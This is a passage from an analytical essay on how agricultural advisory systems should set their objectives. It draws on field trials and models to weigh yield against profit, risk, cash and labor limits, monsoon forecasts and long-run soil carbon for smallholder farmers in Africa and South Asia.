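Something similar happened in Bangladesh, where nearly all rice farmers use urea, a nitrogen fertilizer, and many apply it too early. For *‘Rule-of-Thumb’ Instructions to Improve Fertilizer Management*, Islam and Beg (2021) gave a random half of about 2,000 farmers a leaf color chart, a plastic strip with four shades of green. These farmers learned to hold the chart against the rice leaves every five or ten days, from 21 days after planting until flowering, and to apply a fixed, fairly small amount of urea only if the leaves were too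 pale.

Urea use fell by 8 percent, mainly because farmers waited longer before the first application. Only 56 percent of the farmers offered the chart said they had used it, so the effect on actual users was probably larger. Yields rose by 3 to 7 percent in some versions of the analysis, but the gain was not robust, and the researchers assumed no gain when they calculated the benefits. *Leaf Color Chart for Managing Nitrogen Fertilizer in Lowland Rice in Bangladesh* (Alam, Ladha and colleagues, 2005) had earlier found consistent increases in both yield and profit, but with only 8 to 36 farmers.

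The savings were small. Islam and Beg put them at $2.39 per farmer per season at the full price of urea, against a one-time cost of $2.60 for the chart and training. The government was paying about half the price of urea, so farmers themselves saved closer to $1.17 and the government saved the rest. The chart lasts several seasons, so it can still pay for itself, but farmers had much less to gain from reducing waste than the country as a whole.

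### The case for yield targets

People who set yield targets often know perfectly well that fertilizer costs money. They have other reasons, and some of them are good.

Yield is much easier to measure than profit. A field worker can weigh a harvest, and satellites can estimate yields without a visit, whereas measuring profit requires prices and quantities for every input. In the Bangladesh trial, for example, Islam and Beg could detect an 8 percent fall in urea use, but their estimate of the effect on profit was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, partly because the price data were poor.

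A team doesn't need a full profit survey to correct the worst of the error, however. It can record the harvest and the amount of fertilizer, and then subtract the fertilizer's cost in grain:

net yield = yield − (w/p) · x

In the maize example, a kilogram of nitrogen costs as much as 10 kilograms of maize. Net yield is 1,000 kilograms with no nitrogen, 1,250 at a dose of 50, and 1,000 at a dose of 100. Net yield ranks the doses exactly as net revenue does, and to calculate it the team needs only one quantity and one price ratio beyond what it already collects.

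A second defense of a yield target is national food supply. A government may reasonably want more grain than farmers would grow for their own profit, especially if it fears being unable to import. Duflo and colleagues note that some critics blame the withdrawal of fertilizer subsidies for large falls in farm output. Several governments have brought subsidies back.

But pushing farmers to the yield peak is an expensive way to get grain. In the example, raising nitrogen from 50 to 100 kilograms costs $125 and adds 250 kilograms of maize, or $0.50 a kilogram. The World Bank's *Commodity Markets Outlook* (2026) forecast an average world price of $211 a ton for 2026, about $0.21 a kilogram. Freight to a landlocked country would have to more than double that price before the extra fertilizer became cheaper than importing maize. Maize is also not especially scarce now. The UN's Food and Agriculture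 Organization (FAO, 2026) expects world maize output to stay above its five-year average, although it forecasts a fall in rice production.

Valuing grain more highly doesn't justify the yield target either. If a government thinks maize is worth twice its market price, the best dose in the example rises from 50 to 75 kilograms. At ten times the market price, it is 95. Only free fertilizer or grain of unlimited value would justify 100. A government that wants the harvest from the 75-kilogram dose can subsidize nitrogen to halve its price, which makes that dose the most profitable for farmers. The subsidy appears in the public budget, where people can debate it, whereas a yield target makes farmers pay for the policy, probably without knowing it.

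Subsidies give farmers less reason to avoid waste. Islam and Beg blame heavy subsidies for the overuse they found in Bangladesh.

The third defense is that higher yields make food cheaper for people who buy it, including many smallholders. This is true if enough farmers raise their output and the local market isn't closely tied to world prices. The argument is strong for better seed or better timing, which produce more grain from the same spending, but much weaker for using too much fertilizer.

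A family with 0.4 hectares of the same land eats 900 kilograms of maize a year. At the profitable dose, it harvests 700 kilograms and buys the other 200 at a shop price of $0.35 per kilogram, for $70. At the yield-maximizing dose, it harvests 800 kilograms and buys only 100, but spends another $50 on nitrogen. The shop price would have to fall 43 percent, to $0.20, for the family to break even. A landless worker who buys all her food would gain from a much smaller drop, so someone who cares mainly about urban and landless poverty could still favor the extra fertilizer, but would need to explain why smallholders should pay for it.

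### How 2025 and 2026 prices change the dose

For the example field, the profit-maximizing dose is 100 − 5(w/p), so it changes with the price of nitrogen relative to maize, while the yield-maximizing dose stays at 100.

In late 2025, fertilizer already cost about 17 percent more than a year earlier, according to Food Security Portal's *Fertilizer prices soften but remain constrained by trade policies* (2025). If the price of nitrogen in the example rose by that much, the profitable dose would fall from 50 kilograms to between 41 and 42. According to the World Bank, world maize prices also rose by about 6 percent between 2024 and 2025. The same increase in the price farmers receive would bring the dose back up to about 45 kilograms.

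The changes in 2026 were much larger. After the closure of the Strait of Hormuz disrupted exports, urea reached $857 a ton in April and then averaged $399 in the third quarter, according to World Bank figures quoted in *Urée, phosphates et géopolitique* (Camara, 2026). Farmers pay more than the world price. If freight, bags and dealers added $400 a ton, farmers would have paid about $2.73 per kilogram of nitrogen in April and $1.74 in the third quarter, since urea is 46 percent nitrogen. With maize still at $0.25, the profitable dose is 45 kilograms at the April price and 65 at the later one.

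At April's price, a farmer who followed the yield target would have been $23 per hectare worse off than if she had used no fertilizer. At the third-quarter price, she would have been better off than with no fertilizer, but would still have made $30 per hectare less than with the most profitable dose.

Prices have since eased a little further. The lowest offers in India's latest urea tender were $352 to $356 a ton, according to *Fertilizer Crisis Response Bulletin #34* (2026) from IFDC, a nonprofit that works on fertilizer supply. At $352, the dose in the example rises only to 67. Most suppliers refused to sell at prices that low, and IFDC expects supplies to stay tight for the rest of the year.

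Changes in world prices reach some farmers late or not at all. Where a government fixes the price of urea, the public budget absorbs much of the change. Elsewhere, a dealer may still be selling stock bought months earlier. A calculator should use the price at the shop where the farmer buys and the maize price she can realistically expect, though the maize price is harder to know at planting time.

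Even an outdated price is far better than none. A calculator that still used April's price in the third quarter would recommend 45 kilograms instead of 65. That mistake would cost the farmer about $10 per hectare, a third of what she would lose by following the yield target.

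## Accounting for risk, cash and labor in advice

Advice that earns the most in an average season can leave a family that has no savings hungry in a bad season. Some families also lack the cash or the workers to follow it.

### When the higher average is the worse advice

Suppose a household has $400 of other income each season and no savings. Advice A, a full dose of fertilizer on a high-yielding seed, adds $300 in four seasons out of five but loses $200 in the fifth, when the rains fail. Advice B, a smaller dose on a hardier seed, adds $180 in a good season and $100 in a bad one. A adds $200 on average and B only $164, so a system that maximizes average profit will recommend A.

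Under A, though, the family has to live on $200 in a bad season, whereas under B it never has less than $500. The certainty equivalent is the sure income a person would value as much as a given risky income. With the sharply curved utility function −1/c, where c is consumption, the two certainty equivalents are:

A: 1 ÷ (0.8/700 + 0.2/200) ≈ $467

B: 1 ÷ (0.8/580 + 0.2/500) ≈ $562

The family is better off with B by the equivalent of $95 a season. B is still better under the logarithmic function, which penalizes risk less, but only by $18 ($563 against $545).

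A richer household should choose A instead. With $2,000 of other income and the same −1/c function, A is worth $2,179 and B $2,164. The better choice changes from B to A at about $1,190 of other income. The soil, seed and weather are the same in both cases, so even a perfect model of the plot could not determine which advice is better.

Most advisers don't know a farmer's utility function. A simpler measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome across a chosen share of the worst outcomes, such as the worst fifth of seasons. In those seasons, A loses $200 and B adds $100. A team can calculate CVaR by sorting the results of past or simulated seasons and averaging the lowest fifth.

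One drawback of CVaR is that it counts only the bad seasons, so a plan that added $101 every season would rank above B, even though it earns $63 less on average. Another is that it ranks A and B the same way for rich and poor households, because other income adds the same amount to both plans. Someone therefore has to choose what share of seasons counts as bad to suit the household. In this example, B ranks above A for any share below 70 percent.

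Farmers can sometimes protect against bad seasons by giving up a little average yield. In *Optimal Thompson Sampling strategies for support-aware CVaR bandits*, Baudry, Gautron and colleagues (2020) used a crop model to simulate a million harvests of maize on poor, sandy soil for each of four planting dates. The date with the highest average yield gave 3,629 kilograms per hectare, but 1,059 in the worst fifth of seasons. Planting 15 days later lowered the average yield by 43 kilograms and raised the yield in the worst fifth by 456.

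### An algorithm that learns from the worst seasons

A real advisory service learns from only a few hundred harvests a year, whereas a simulator can run a million seasons, and farmers bear the losses from the service's mistakes while it learns. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, in which an algorithm repeatedly picks one of several options, sees the result, and has to balance trying uncertain options against using the one that looks best so far. Most such algorithms maximize the average result, but *Towards an efficient and risk aware strategy for guiding farmers* (Gautron, Baudry and colleagues, 2022) adapts one to maximize CVaR and uses it to choose among ten nitrogen practices for maize in southern Mali.

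They scored each harvest by the yield gained from fertilizer minus 15 kilograms of grain for every kilogram of nitrogen. This is the net-yield formula with a price ratio of 15, apart from a constant. The researchers took that number from the average yield response of African farmers rather than from prices, so a team that copies the method should put in the local price ratio. For each soil type, the algorithm then works as follows:

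1. It gives every practice one imaginary score of 4,000 kilograms per hectare, about the highest possible, so that each practice gets a chance.
2. For each farmer, it puts random weights on the past scores of every practice and calculates the weighted average of the worst 30 percent.
3. It recommends the practice with the highest result.
4. After the harvest, it adds the farmers' new scores to the record.

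The random weights make the algorithm explore. If a practice has only three past scores, its estimated CVaR changes a lot from one draw to the next, so it sometimes ranks first and a farmer tries it. With 300 scores, the weights largely cancel out and the estimate settles near the true CVaR. A team can change the objective by changing only the CVaR level. Raising it from 30 to 100 percent makes the method maximize the average again.

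Gautron and colleagues tested the algorithm on 500 simulated farmers over 20 years. They compared it with trying all ten practices equally for three or five years and then moving everyone to whichever did best. Over the first four years, the worst 30 percent of scores averaged 318 kilograms per hectare with the algorithm, compared with 168 for the alternative with three years of testing and 74 with five. The algorithm also offered the most promising practices first to the farmers who had done worst so far.

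Real farmers would probably benefit less than the simulated ones, because each simulated crop had its own randomly generated weather, whereas real neighbors share droughts. Three hundred harvests from one season contain little more information about rainfall than one harvest does, so a real service could need many years to learn what happens in the worst 30 percent of seasons. As a partial remedy, Baudry and colleagues suggest learning starting estimates in a crop simulator and refining them in the field.

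### Telling farmers how much returns vary

Even with a good algorithm, someone has to decide how much weight to give bad seasons, and a farming family knows its savings and debts better than any adviser. Instead of choosing that weight itself, an advisory service can tell farmers how much their returns might vary and leave the decision to them.

Oyinbo, Chamberlin and colleagues (2021), in *Digital extension, price risk, and farm performance*, tested this with 792 households in 99 villages in northern Nigeria. They randomly assigned 33 villages to each of three groups. The first group received the usual blanket fertilizer advice. In the second, field agents used an app to give site-specific advice and the expected profit at the current maize price. The third received the same advice and also learned how profit would change at low, middle and high maize prices. In 2017 these prices were 6,625,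 8,086 and 10,569 naira per 100-kilogram bag, taken from nine years of post-harvest prices.

The table shows effects per hectare after two years, relative to blanket advice, with standard errors in brackets. Net revenue here includes a deduction for family labor, valued at the local wage.

| Outcome | Starting level with blanket advice | Effect of site-specific advice | Effect of site-specific advice with price range |
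|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrients applied | 102 kg | +3.4 kg (6.4) | +15.4 kg (6.3) |
| Maize yield | 2.13 tons | +0.19 tons (0.07) | +0.37 tons (0.07) |
| Production costs | 75,118 naira | +8,237 naira (3,562) | +12,414 naira (3,736) |
| Net revenue | 148,247 naira | +7,454 naira (5,580) | +20,827 naira (5,166) |

Farmers who saw the price range earned about $68 more per hectare, a gain of 14 percent. Those who got only site-specific advice had a gain too small to distinguish from zero. VoxDev's *Customised information improves agricultural extension uptake in Nigeria* (2022) reports a 25 percent increase in fertilizer use, but this applies only to farmers who began below the recommended rate. For the whole group, the increase was 15 percent, which closed about a tenth of the gap between farmers' previous use and the app's recommendation.

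The price range may have helped because it reassured farmers about risk, or only because it gave them a better estimate of the price they would get after harvest. The app couldn't handle rainfall records, so farmers learned nothing from it about the risk of a failed crop, which may worry them more than a low price.

A new trial by some of the same researchers covers both risks. *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty* assigns 240 villages to four equal groups, each with 420 households. Every household can use a chatbot on Telegram, a messaging app. In the comparison group, the chatbot gives a single figure for the expected return on fertilizer. In the other three, it describes a range of harvests and prices and adjusts its profit estimates for risk. One of these three groups also watches a short video about risk. Another plays an investment game with real rewards,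 which encourages farmers to ask the chatbot about the odds. The trial runs until December 2027 and has no published results yet. It can show whether information about risk helps, but it can't measure the effect of the chatbot itself because every household has access to it.

The researchers will have to interpret farm margins carefully, because a household that switched from advice A to advice B after learning the odds would be better off even though its average income would fall by $36. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, similarly prove that an accurate weather forecast can benefit risk-averse farmers while lowering their expected profit. A good season during the trial would make the cautious choice look even worse.

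### Cash and labor as limits

In the first Nigerian trial, only the wealthier half of households used more fertilizer because of the advice. Poorer farmers may have been more afraid of a loss, or they may not have had the money. These explanations call for different remedies, since a safer recommendation doesn't help a family that can't pay for it. The app recommended the correct spray to the Kenyan maize farmer Pethe describes, but using it was never an option for her.

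A system can build this into its calculation by searching only among plans the household can carry out:

choose the plan with the highest expected welfare, provided that cash needed before harvest ≤ cash available, and days of work needed each week ≤ days available

The most profitable dose on the example maize field from the discussion of yield targets was 50 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare, which costs $125. Suppose a farmer with one hectare has $50, enough for 20 kilograms. If she applies the recommended rate to as much land as she can, she covers 0.4 hectares and gains $25. If she spreads the 20 kilograms over the whole hectare, she gains $40, because the first kilograms on any piece of land raise the yield most. A calculator that accounted for her budget would recommend spreading the nitrogen, but one that reports only the best dose per hectare would lead her towards the less profitable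 plan.

Labor limits matter most in the busy weeks. If careful fertilizer placement takes 30 days of work in the two weeks after planting, two adults working six days a week can supply only 24. Hiring someone for the other six days at $3 a day costs $18, so a household short of labor also needs more cash. In the Nigerian trial, farmers changed how they applied fertilizer more readily than how much they bought. After two years, the price-range advice had raised the share of farmers who placed fertilizer beside each plant by 23 percentage points. Oyinbo and colleagues suggest that cash was scarcer than labor there, or that better placement seemed less risky than buying more fertilizer.

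*The joint effects of information and financing constraints on technology adoption* (Harou et al., 2022) describes a trial in Tanzania that gave some maize farmers fertilizer recommendations based on tests of their soil, some a voucher worth about $40, some both, and others neither. Advice alone did not increase fertilizer use. Farmers who received both increased their use more than twice as much as those who received the voucher alone, and were the only group to harvest more. Their gain was worth about seven days' wages after the full cost of the inputs and soil tests.

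That gain did not last. *Relaxing Credit and Information Constraints* (Tamim, Harou and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 resurvey of 920 of the original 1,050 households. The vouchers had ended three years earlier, and by then every farmer had received soil-based advice. Fertilizer use and yields were about the same in all groups. Even farmers who had seen the benefits of fertilizer had gone back to their old amounts, which suggests they lacked money at planting time rather than knowledge. A severe drought in 2016 may also have used up their cash. Satellite estimates agree with the 2019 result but show no yield gain for any group in 2016. Tamim and colleagues trust the original finding because satellites measure small, mixed plots poorly and farmers had to recall their 2016 plot boundaries three years later. The evidence for a rise in fertilizer use is therefore stronger than the evidence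 for a rise in yield.

Farmers who are given money don't always follow the advice, either. *Soil tests, vouchers, and the limits of site-specific fertilizer recommendations* (Assefa, Atkinson and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trial with 2,034 households in Malawi. Soil-test advice alone changed nothing. Adding a voucher worth about $100 raised fertilizer use and maize yields substantially, but farmers spent it on the two products in the government's standard subsidy package, regardless of their soil-test advice. Almost nobody bought lime or potassium. In Tanzania, by contrast, half of the farmers who received both advice and a voucher used ammonium sulfate, which their soils needed, compared with 4 percent of those who received only the voucher.

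Assefa and colleagues can't tell whether Malawi's dealers lacked the recommended products or farmers distrusted them. A system should at least check what the nearest shop sells. The extra maize was worth less than the voucher at farm-gate prices, so the program cost more than it produced, even though the farmers gained.

### Monsoon forecasts and the decision to plant

Farmers who rely on rain have to decide when to plant before they know what the season's weather will be. Seedlings planted after an early shower can die if a dry spell follows, but farmers who wait too long lose part of the growing season. A forecast can help, though the most accurate one is not necessarily the most useful.

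Suppose one forecast gives the right date in nine years out of ten and is three weeks too early in the tenth, for an average error of 2.1 days. Another is off by four days every year, sometimes early and sometimes late. If a four-day error costs a farmer $5 and planting three weeks early costs her $200 in lost crops, following the forecast with the smaller average error costs her an average of $20 a year, while following the other costs $5.

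Developers typically train AI weather models to minimize errors averaged over the whole globe. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) instead tested such models on how well they predicted the local start of continuous monsoon rain in India. It also counted false alarms, forecasts that would lead farmers to plant much too early. For forecasts up to 15 days ahead in India's main monsoon region, most models predicted the date about two days more accurately than the historical average did, but their false-alarm rates were about the same. The false-alarm rate may matter more than the accuracy of the date to a family that can't afford to buy seed again after planting too early.

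A forecast also has to improve on what the farmer already knows. By late June, a farmer with dry fields knows that the monsoon has not started. Aitken and colleagues give an example from one region where historical dates alone imply a 9 percent chance that the rains will start in the week after June 26. Taking into account that they haven't started yet raises the chance to 42 percent. An AI model could easily improve on the 9 percent estimate and still mislead a farmer who knows the rains haven't started. At longer ranges, the AI models alone did not reliably beat historical dates updated in this way, so the researchers combined the two.

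India's agriculture ministry used the combined forecasts in the monsoon messages it sent to farmers in 2025. The messages gave probabilities rather than a single date, because farmers with different savings should act on different odds. If a farmer gains $60 by planting early when the rains hold and loses $60 when they fail, planting early pays on average as long as the chance of failure is below 50 percent. A farmer who would lose $240, because she can't afford to replant, should wait unless the chance of failure is below 20 percent. At a 30 percent risk, only the first farmer should plant early, so a single date would be wrong for one of them.

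The 2025 season was a good test of accuracy. The monsoon reached southern India very early and then stalled for more than two weeks, and the models predicted the pause. Their accuracy doesn't show how much farmers gained. Aitken and colleagues argue that researchers should check whether farmers change their decisions, since profits in one season depend too much on luck. This check works only if farmers understand the forecast correctly, because a misleading message can also change decisions.

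An earlier randomized trial in the Indian state of Telangana measured both decisions and welfare. *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, describes the trial, which Fiona Burlig and co-authors ran in 250 villages. About 40 days before the monsoon, farmers in 100 of the villages received an accurate forecast that predicted an average start date. This was bad news for farmers who had expected early rain, and they cut their planted area by 22 percent. It was good news for those who had expected late rain, and they raised theirs by 21 percent. Farmers who had already expected the right date changed nothing. An average over all farmers could have hidden these opposite effects.

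Farm profits fell by an estimated $341 among farmers who got bad news from the forecast and rose by $493 among those who got good news. These estimates are imprecise and leave out farms hit by severe flooding. Farmers who planted less also appear to have put more effort into other businesses. Food consumption per person rose by 7 percent across all farmers who received the forecast, so it helped on average even though farm profits fell for some.

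In 2026, the India Meteorological Department launched its own AI monsoon model (Mukherjee, 2026, *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*) and, the same month, forecast that the monsoon would reach the southern state of Kerala by May 26, five days earlier than usual (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026, *When the rains miss ‘Ashar’*). The monsoon arrived late (Sangomla, 2026, *Monsoon 2026 has arrived*), and erratic rain in June then shortened the time farmers had for sowing. Even a perfect forecast for Kerala would have been little help to most farmers, because the monsoon's arrival date there correlates only weakly with when the rains start in the rest of the country.

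## Accounting for soil over many seasons

Advice can fit a family's savings, cash and labor this season and still leave its land poorer for the next one. Soil is a stock, as pasture is for a herder. Each season's choices raise or lower it, and the family starts the next season with whatever is left. In symbols:

Sₜ₊₁ = Sₜ + g(Sₜ, xₜ)

Here Sₜ is the soil stock at the start of season t, xₜ is what the farmer does that season, and g is the resulting change.

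Berazneva (2014), in *Agricultural productivity and soil carbon dynamics*, built such an equation for maize farms in the highlands of western Kenya. Her yield figures come from an experiment on smallholders' farms between 2005 and 2012, and her soil figures from a standard simulation of how carbon breaks down. The stock is soil carbon, the main ingredient of organic matter, in tons per hectare:

Sₜ₊₁ = Sₜ − 0.11 Sₜ + 4.45 aₜ^0.79

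The variable a is the share of the maize residue (stalks, leaves and cobs) that the farmer leaves on the field. Microbes break down 11 percent of the soil's carbon each year, and the residue can return up to 4.45 tons of carbon per hectare. A hectare with 33 tons of carbon gains about 0.8 tons in a year if the farmer leaves all the residue, and loses 3.6 tons if she takes it all away for fodder and fuel.

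### What a ton of soil carbon is worth

The shadow price of soil is what one more unit of it, at the start of next season, would add to the value of that harvest and all later ones. In Berazneva's model, an extra ton of carbon raises the value of the first harvest by about $23. A year later, 89 percent of that ton remains, and at a discount rate of 10 percent the farmer divides the second year's gain by 1.10. Adding up the gains from every year gives the shadow price:

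23 × (1 + 0.89/1.10 + (0.89/1.10)² + …) ≈ $120

*Agricultural Productivity and Soil Carbon Dynamics* (Berazneva, Conrad and colleagues, 2019), the published version of the model, gives a range of $95 to $168.

A one-season objective sets this price to zero. It counts no harvest after the current one, so soil left at the end of the season adds nothing to the score. In Berazneva's model, a hectare's residue is worth $397 for other uses, and leaving it on the field helps only later crops. A calculator with a one-season objective would therefore tell the farmer to remove all of it. If she leaves it all, however, next year's soil has 4.45 more tons of carbon, worth about $485 in today's money. A team can keep its one-season profit calculation and correct the error by adding one term:

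season's score = net revenue + (shadow price ÷ 1.10) × change in soil stock

Running soil down can be the most profitable choice for a farmer even when the soil's shadow price is positive. At a 10 percent discount rate, the most profitable plan in the model settles at 36 tons of carbon per hectare. A farmer who starts with 20 tons builds the soil up to that level, but one who starts with 55 lets it decline, because each extra ton adds less when the soil already has plenty. Total future profits, in today's money, are $5,332 for the hectare that starts with 55 tons and $1,133 for the one that starts with 20, a difference of $120 per ton of carbon.

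### Two practices over ten seasons

Suppose practice A earns $100 in the first season and 5 percent less in each later season, because it wears out the soil. Practice B earns $85 every season. The table shows total earnings over ten seasons, with the first season at full value.

| Discount rate per season | Practice A | Practice B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $803 | $850 |
| 10% | $564 | $575 |
| 15% | $490 | $491 |
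| 20% | $434 | $428 |

A is better over one season. Over ten seasons, B is better at low discount rates, and A becomes better just above 15 percent. Even without discounting, A's total earnings stay ahead of B's through the seventh season. After a three-year trial, A would have earned $285 and B $255, so researchers would recommend the wrong practice unless they also noticed that A's earnings were falling.

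These totals leave out the value of the land after season ten, when A would earn about $60 a season and B would still earn $85. If both trends continued indefinitely, B would be the better choice at any discount rate up to about 28 percent.

Some families have good reasons to discount heavily. A household that borrows at high interest to eat before the harvest can't easily wait eight seasons for B to pay off. A tenant may not be on the land by then. If she discounts at 10 percent and has more than a one-in-seven chance of losing the plot each season, A is better for her, even when she counts every future season she might farm there. The next farmer is then left with the damaged soil. A more accurate calculator couldn't change her choice, but a longer lease or a landlord who shares the cost of B could. Ghosh, Zhang and colleagues, in *Understanding soil health in practice*, likewise name insecure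 land tenure as a reason Indian farmers avoid practices that lower yields now and improve the soil later.

The discount rate also changes the best long-run plan in the Kenyan model. At 5 percent, the plan leaves all the residue on the field. At 10 percent it leaves 86 percent of the residue, and at 15 percent only 41 percent. At 15 percent, the farmer also buys more nitrogen to make up for her poorer soil, 130 kilograms per hectare compared with 80 at 10 percent.

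The discount rate implied by farmers' current practices may reflect their constraints as well as their preferences. Berazneva and colleagues estimate that practices in the region imply rates of 5 to 25 percent, a range that includes the switch point between A and B, but they also blame missing information and poorly working markets for low yields. A farmer who removes her residue because she can't get a loan may care about the future as much as anyone, so a system that assigned her a 25 percent rate would be treating her lack of credit as a preference.

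### How soil declines

Every harvest removes nutrients from the field, and when farmers don't replace them, the soil becomes less fertile. This is called nutrient mining. *Soil Management for Smallholders* (Berazneva and Güereña, 2019) reports that farms in western Kenya harvest about 1.7 tons of maize and apply about 18 kilograms of fertilizer per hectare. Maize grain is roughly 1.5 percent nitrogen, so the harvest removes about 25 kilograms of nitrogen, more than the fertilizer could replace even if it were pure nitrogen. Manure and beans return some nitrogen to the soil.

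Organic matter helps soil hold water and nutrients. It declines when farmers plow often and remove crop residue, and recovers when they rest the land, which few can still do. *Sustainable Intensification in Jeopardy* (Burke, Snapp and colleagues, 2021) reports that the share of farmland left fallow in sub-Saharan Africa fell from 40 percent in 1960 to 15 percent in 2011.

Nitrogen fertilizer can damage soil by making it more acidic. Microbes release acid when they convert the ammonium from urea and similar fertilizers into nitrate. If rain then washes the nitrate below the roots, the acid stays behind. In very acid soil, dissolved aluminum damages roots and phosphorus becomes harder for plants to take up. *Understanding Fertilizer Effectiveness and Adoption on Maize in Zambia*, which covers 1,453 fields, estimates that the crop's response to fertilizer changes sharply at a pH between 5.4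 and 5.6. Lime can correct the acidity.

Erosion removes the topsoil, which holds most of the organic matter. This loss is the hardest to reverse because a farmer can buy lime or nitrogen but can't practically replace a layer of soil. *Yield Response of Dryland Cereals to Fertilizer on Smallholder Farms in Mali* finds that erosion-control structures affect both yields and how much farmers gain from fertilizer.

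### Poor soil and the return on fertilizer

Degraded soil can make fertilizer a bad purchase. Marenya and Barrett (2009) found in *State-conditional Fertilizer Yield Response on Western Kenyan Farms* that fertilizer was profitable on average but not on about a third of maize plots, where the soil had too little organic matter for the crop to use the fertilizer well. Poorer farmers were more likely to work such plots.

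A calculator that maximizes one season's profit would correctly advise those farmers not to buy fertilizer. But it would give the same advice in later years, because its objective places no value on repairing the soil. Profit is usually a better target than yield, but maximizing it one season at a time can keep a poor family poor. A system that counted future seasons might recommend manure and residue first, and fertilizer once the plot could respond to it.

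Soil carbon doesn't affect the response to fertilizer in the same way everywhere. Berazneva's yield equation implies that the first kilogram of nitrogen adds about 23 kilograms of maize on a depleted hectare and only 15 on a fertile one, presumably because fertile soil already supplies much of the nitrogen. This result and Marenya and Barrett's can both be right, because a soil that lacks only nitrogen responds well to it, whereas a badly degraded soil may also lack water, phosphorus or something else. Marenya and Barrett studied ordinary farmers' plots, which probably included more badly degraded soil than the experiment did. A calculator should therefore estimate the response from local fields.

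The evidence from Malawi is more worrying but harder to interpret. Burke, Snapp and their co-authors compiled seven studies of how much extra maize farmers got from each kilogram of nitrogen. The average was about 14 kilograms in data from 1984 to 1995, 9 in data from 2006 to 2009, and only 2 in data from 2014 to 2018. If maize sells for $0.25 a kilogram, the extra maize from a kilogram of nitrogen was worth about $3.50 in the earliest period but only about $0.50 in the latest, which is less than the price of the nitrogen if it costs $2.50 a kilogram.

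The researchers think soil degradation is the likely cause, mainly because they could rule out several others. Farmers were using more fertilizer, and rainfall had not clearly declined. But the seven studies covered different regions and used different methods. The latest, *An in-depth examination of maize yield response to fertilizer in Central Malawi* (2020), weighed harvests directly and covered only part of the country. It also found that the response depended on weeding within four weeks of planting and on whether the soil had at least 0.94 percent carbon, so weeds may explain some of the low response.

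A randomized trial in the same part of Malawi is another reason for caution. In the voucher program that Assefa and colleagues studied, farmers applied about 30 kilograms more fertilizer to the tested plot and harvested 19 percent more maize from it. At a response of 2 kilograms of maize per kilogram of nitrogen, that much fertilizer would have added less than 30 kilograms of maize, far below 19 percent of a normal plot's harvest. The true response there is probably well above 2, though it may still be lower than in the 1980s.

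Burke, Jayne and Snapp (2022), in *Nitrogen efficiency by soil quality and management regimes on Malawi farms*, again found a surprisingly low response to nitrogen across more than 1,000 fields, and found that weeding, crop rotation and manure improved it. Farmers who dug manure and a variety of crop residues into their soil for a few years raised its labile carbon, the part that microbes break down fastest.

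### Too little fertilizer in Africa, too much urea in South Asia

Protecting soil often means using less fertilizer in parts of South Asia, but not everywhere. ISEC, a research institute in Bengaluru, blames subsidies that favor urea for unbalanced fertilizer use and soil degradation in India (ISEC, 2026). Rice farmers in Bangladesh cut their urea use by 8 percent with no clear loss of yield once they had a leaf color chart.

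In much of Africa, farmers use too little fertilizer. The long-run plan in Berazneva's model applies 80 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare, several times what farmers in western Kenya use, and produces more than twice their yield. A bigger crop also leaves more stalks and roots, which can add organic matter to the soil. Ling, Dungait and Delgado‐Baquerizo (2025), in *Soil organic carbon thresholds control fertilizer effects on carbon accrual in croplands*, combined a worldwide analysis of earlier studies with field experiments and found that nitrogen fertilizer tends to build up carbon from plant fragments in soils with less than 1.5 percent carbon. Many of the degraded African fields are below that level.

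The benefit is smaller if the family uses the residue for something else. Berazneva (2013) reports that households in western Kenya left about 47 percent of their maize residue on the field, fed 25 percent to livestock and burned 22 percent as cooking fuel. The extra residue from a bigger harvest might mostly go back to the soil if the family already has enough fodder and fuel, or the family might feed it to another cow. Berazneva and Güereña estimate that residue makes up about 23 percent of the median household's income, so a calculator that treats it as free would recommend leaving too much on the field.

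Site-specific advice can raise or lower fertilizer use. *Sustainable maize intensification through site-specific nutrient management advice* (Maertens, Oyinbo and colleagues, 2023) cites a review of 61 studies, nearly all from Asia, in which such advice reduced fertilizer use by 10 percent and raised yields by 12 percent. In the Nigerian trial of site-specific advice that the paper reanalyzes, the group that saw the price range used more fertilizer.

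That group's greenhouse gas emissions rose by 148 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent per hectare, or 18 percent. Emissions per ton of maize did not clearly change on average, although they fell by 12 to 17 percent at the high end of the range. The researchers calculated these figures from the fertilizer farmers applied, using standard emission factors. They did not measure gases or soil. A rough nitrogen balance suggests that the advice did not speed up nutrient mining. The farmers added about 11 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare, and their extra 380 kilograms of maize would have removed about 6 kilograms.

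Maertens and colleagues also report how much maize farmers harvested per kilogram of nutrients they applied. This ratio is useful where farmers overuse fertilizer but is a poor target where they use very little. A farmer who applies 5 kilograms of nitrogen and harvests a ton of maize has a ratio of 200, about three times the Nigerian average, because the soil supplies most of the nutrients. An advisory service could raise the ratio by telling her to buy less fertilizer, but her soil would then decline faster.

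### Choosing a soil measurement

A team that wants to include soil in its objective has to measure it, and the cheapest measurements are often the least useful for tracking long-term change.

| Measurement | Cost | Main sources of error | Time to show a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrients added minus nutrients harvested | Almost nothing if the service already records fertilizer and yield | Faulty recall, and losses to rain and erosion | One season |
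| Acidity (pH) | Low | Differences within a field and between sampling dates | A season or two after liming, years for a slow decline |
| Labile carbon | Moderate | Recent manure and time of year | A few years |
| Total carbon | Moderate | Differences within a field | Five years or more |
| Microbial activity | High | Temperature, moisture and handling of samples | Weeks or months |
| Crop response to nitrogen | High, since it needs a comparison strip and weighed harvests | Weather and weeds | Several seasons |
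| Satellite greenness | Very low per plot | Rain, crop choice and fertilizer | Ten years or more |

Total soil carbon is a poor guide to one farmer's progress. In Berazneva's equation, a hectare that starts with 33 tons and keeps all its residue gains only 2.5 percent in the first year. If a soil test is typically off by 10 percent, the gain takes about five years to match the error. A program that tests 400 plots can detect smaller gains, because random errors mostly cancel out and the average would be off by only about half a percent.

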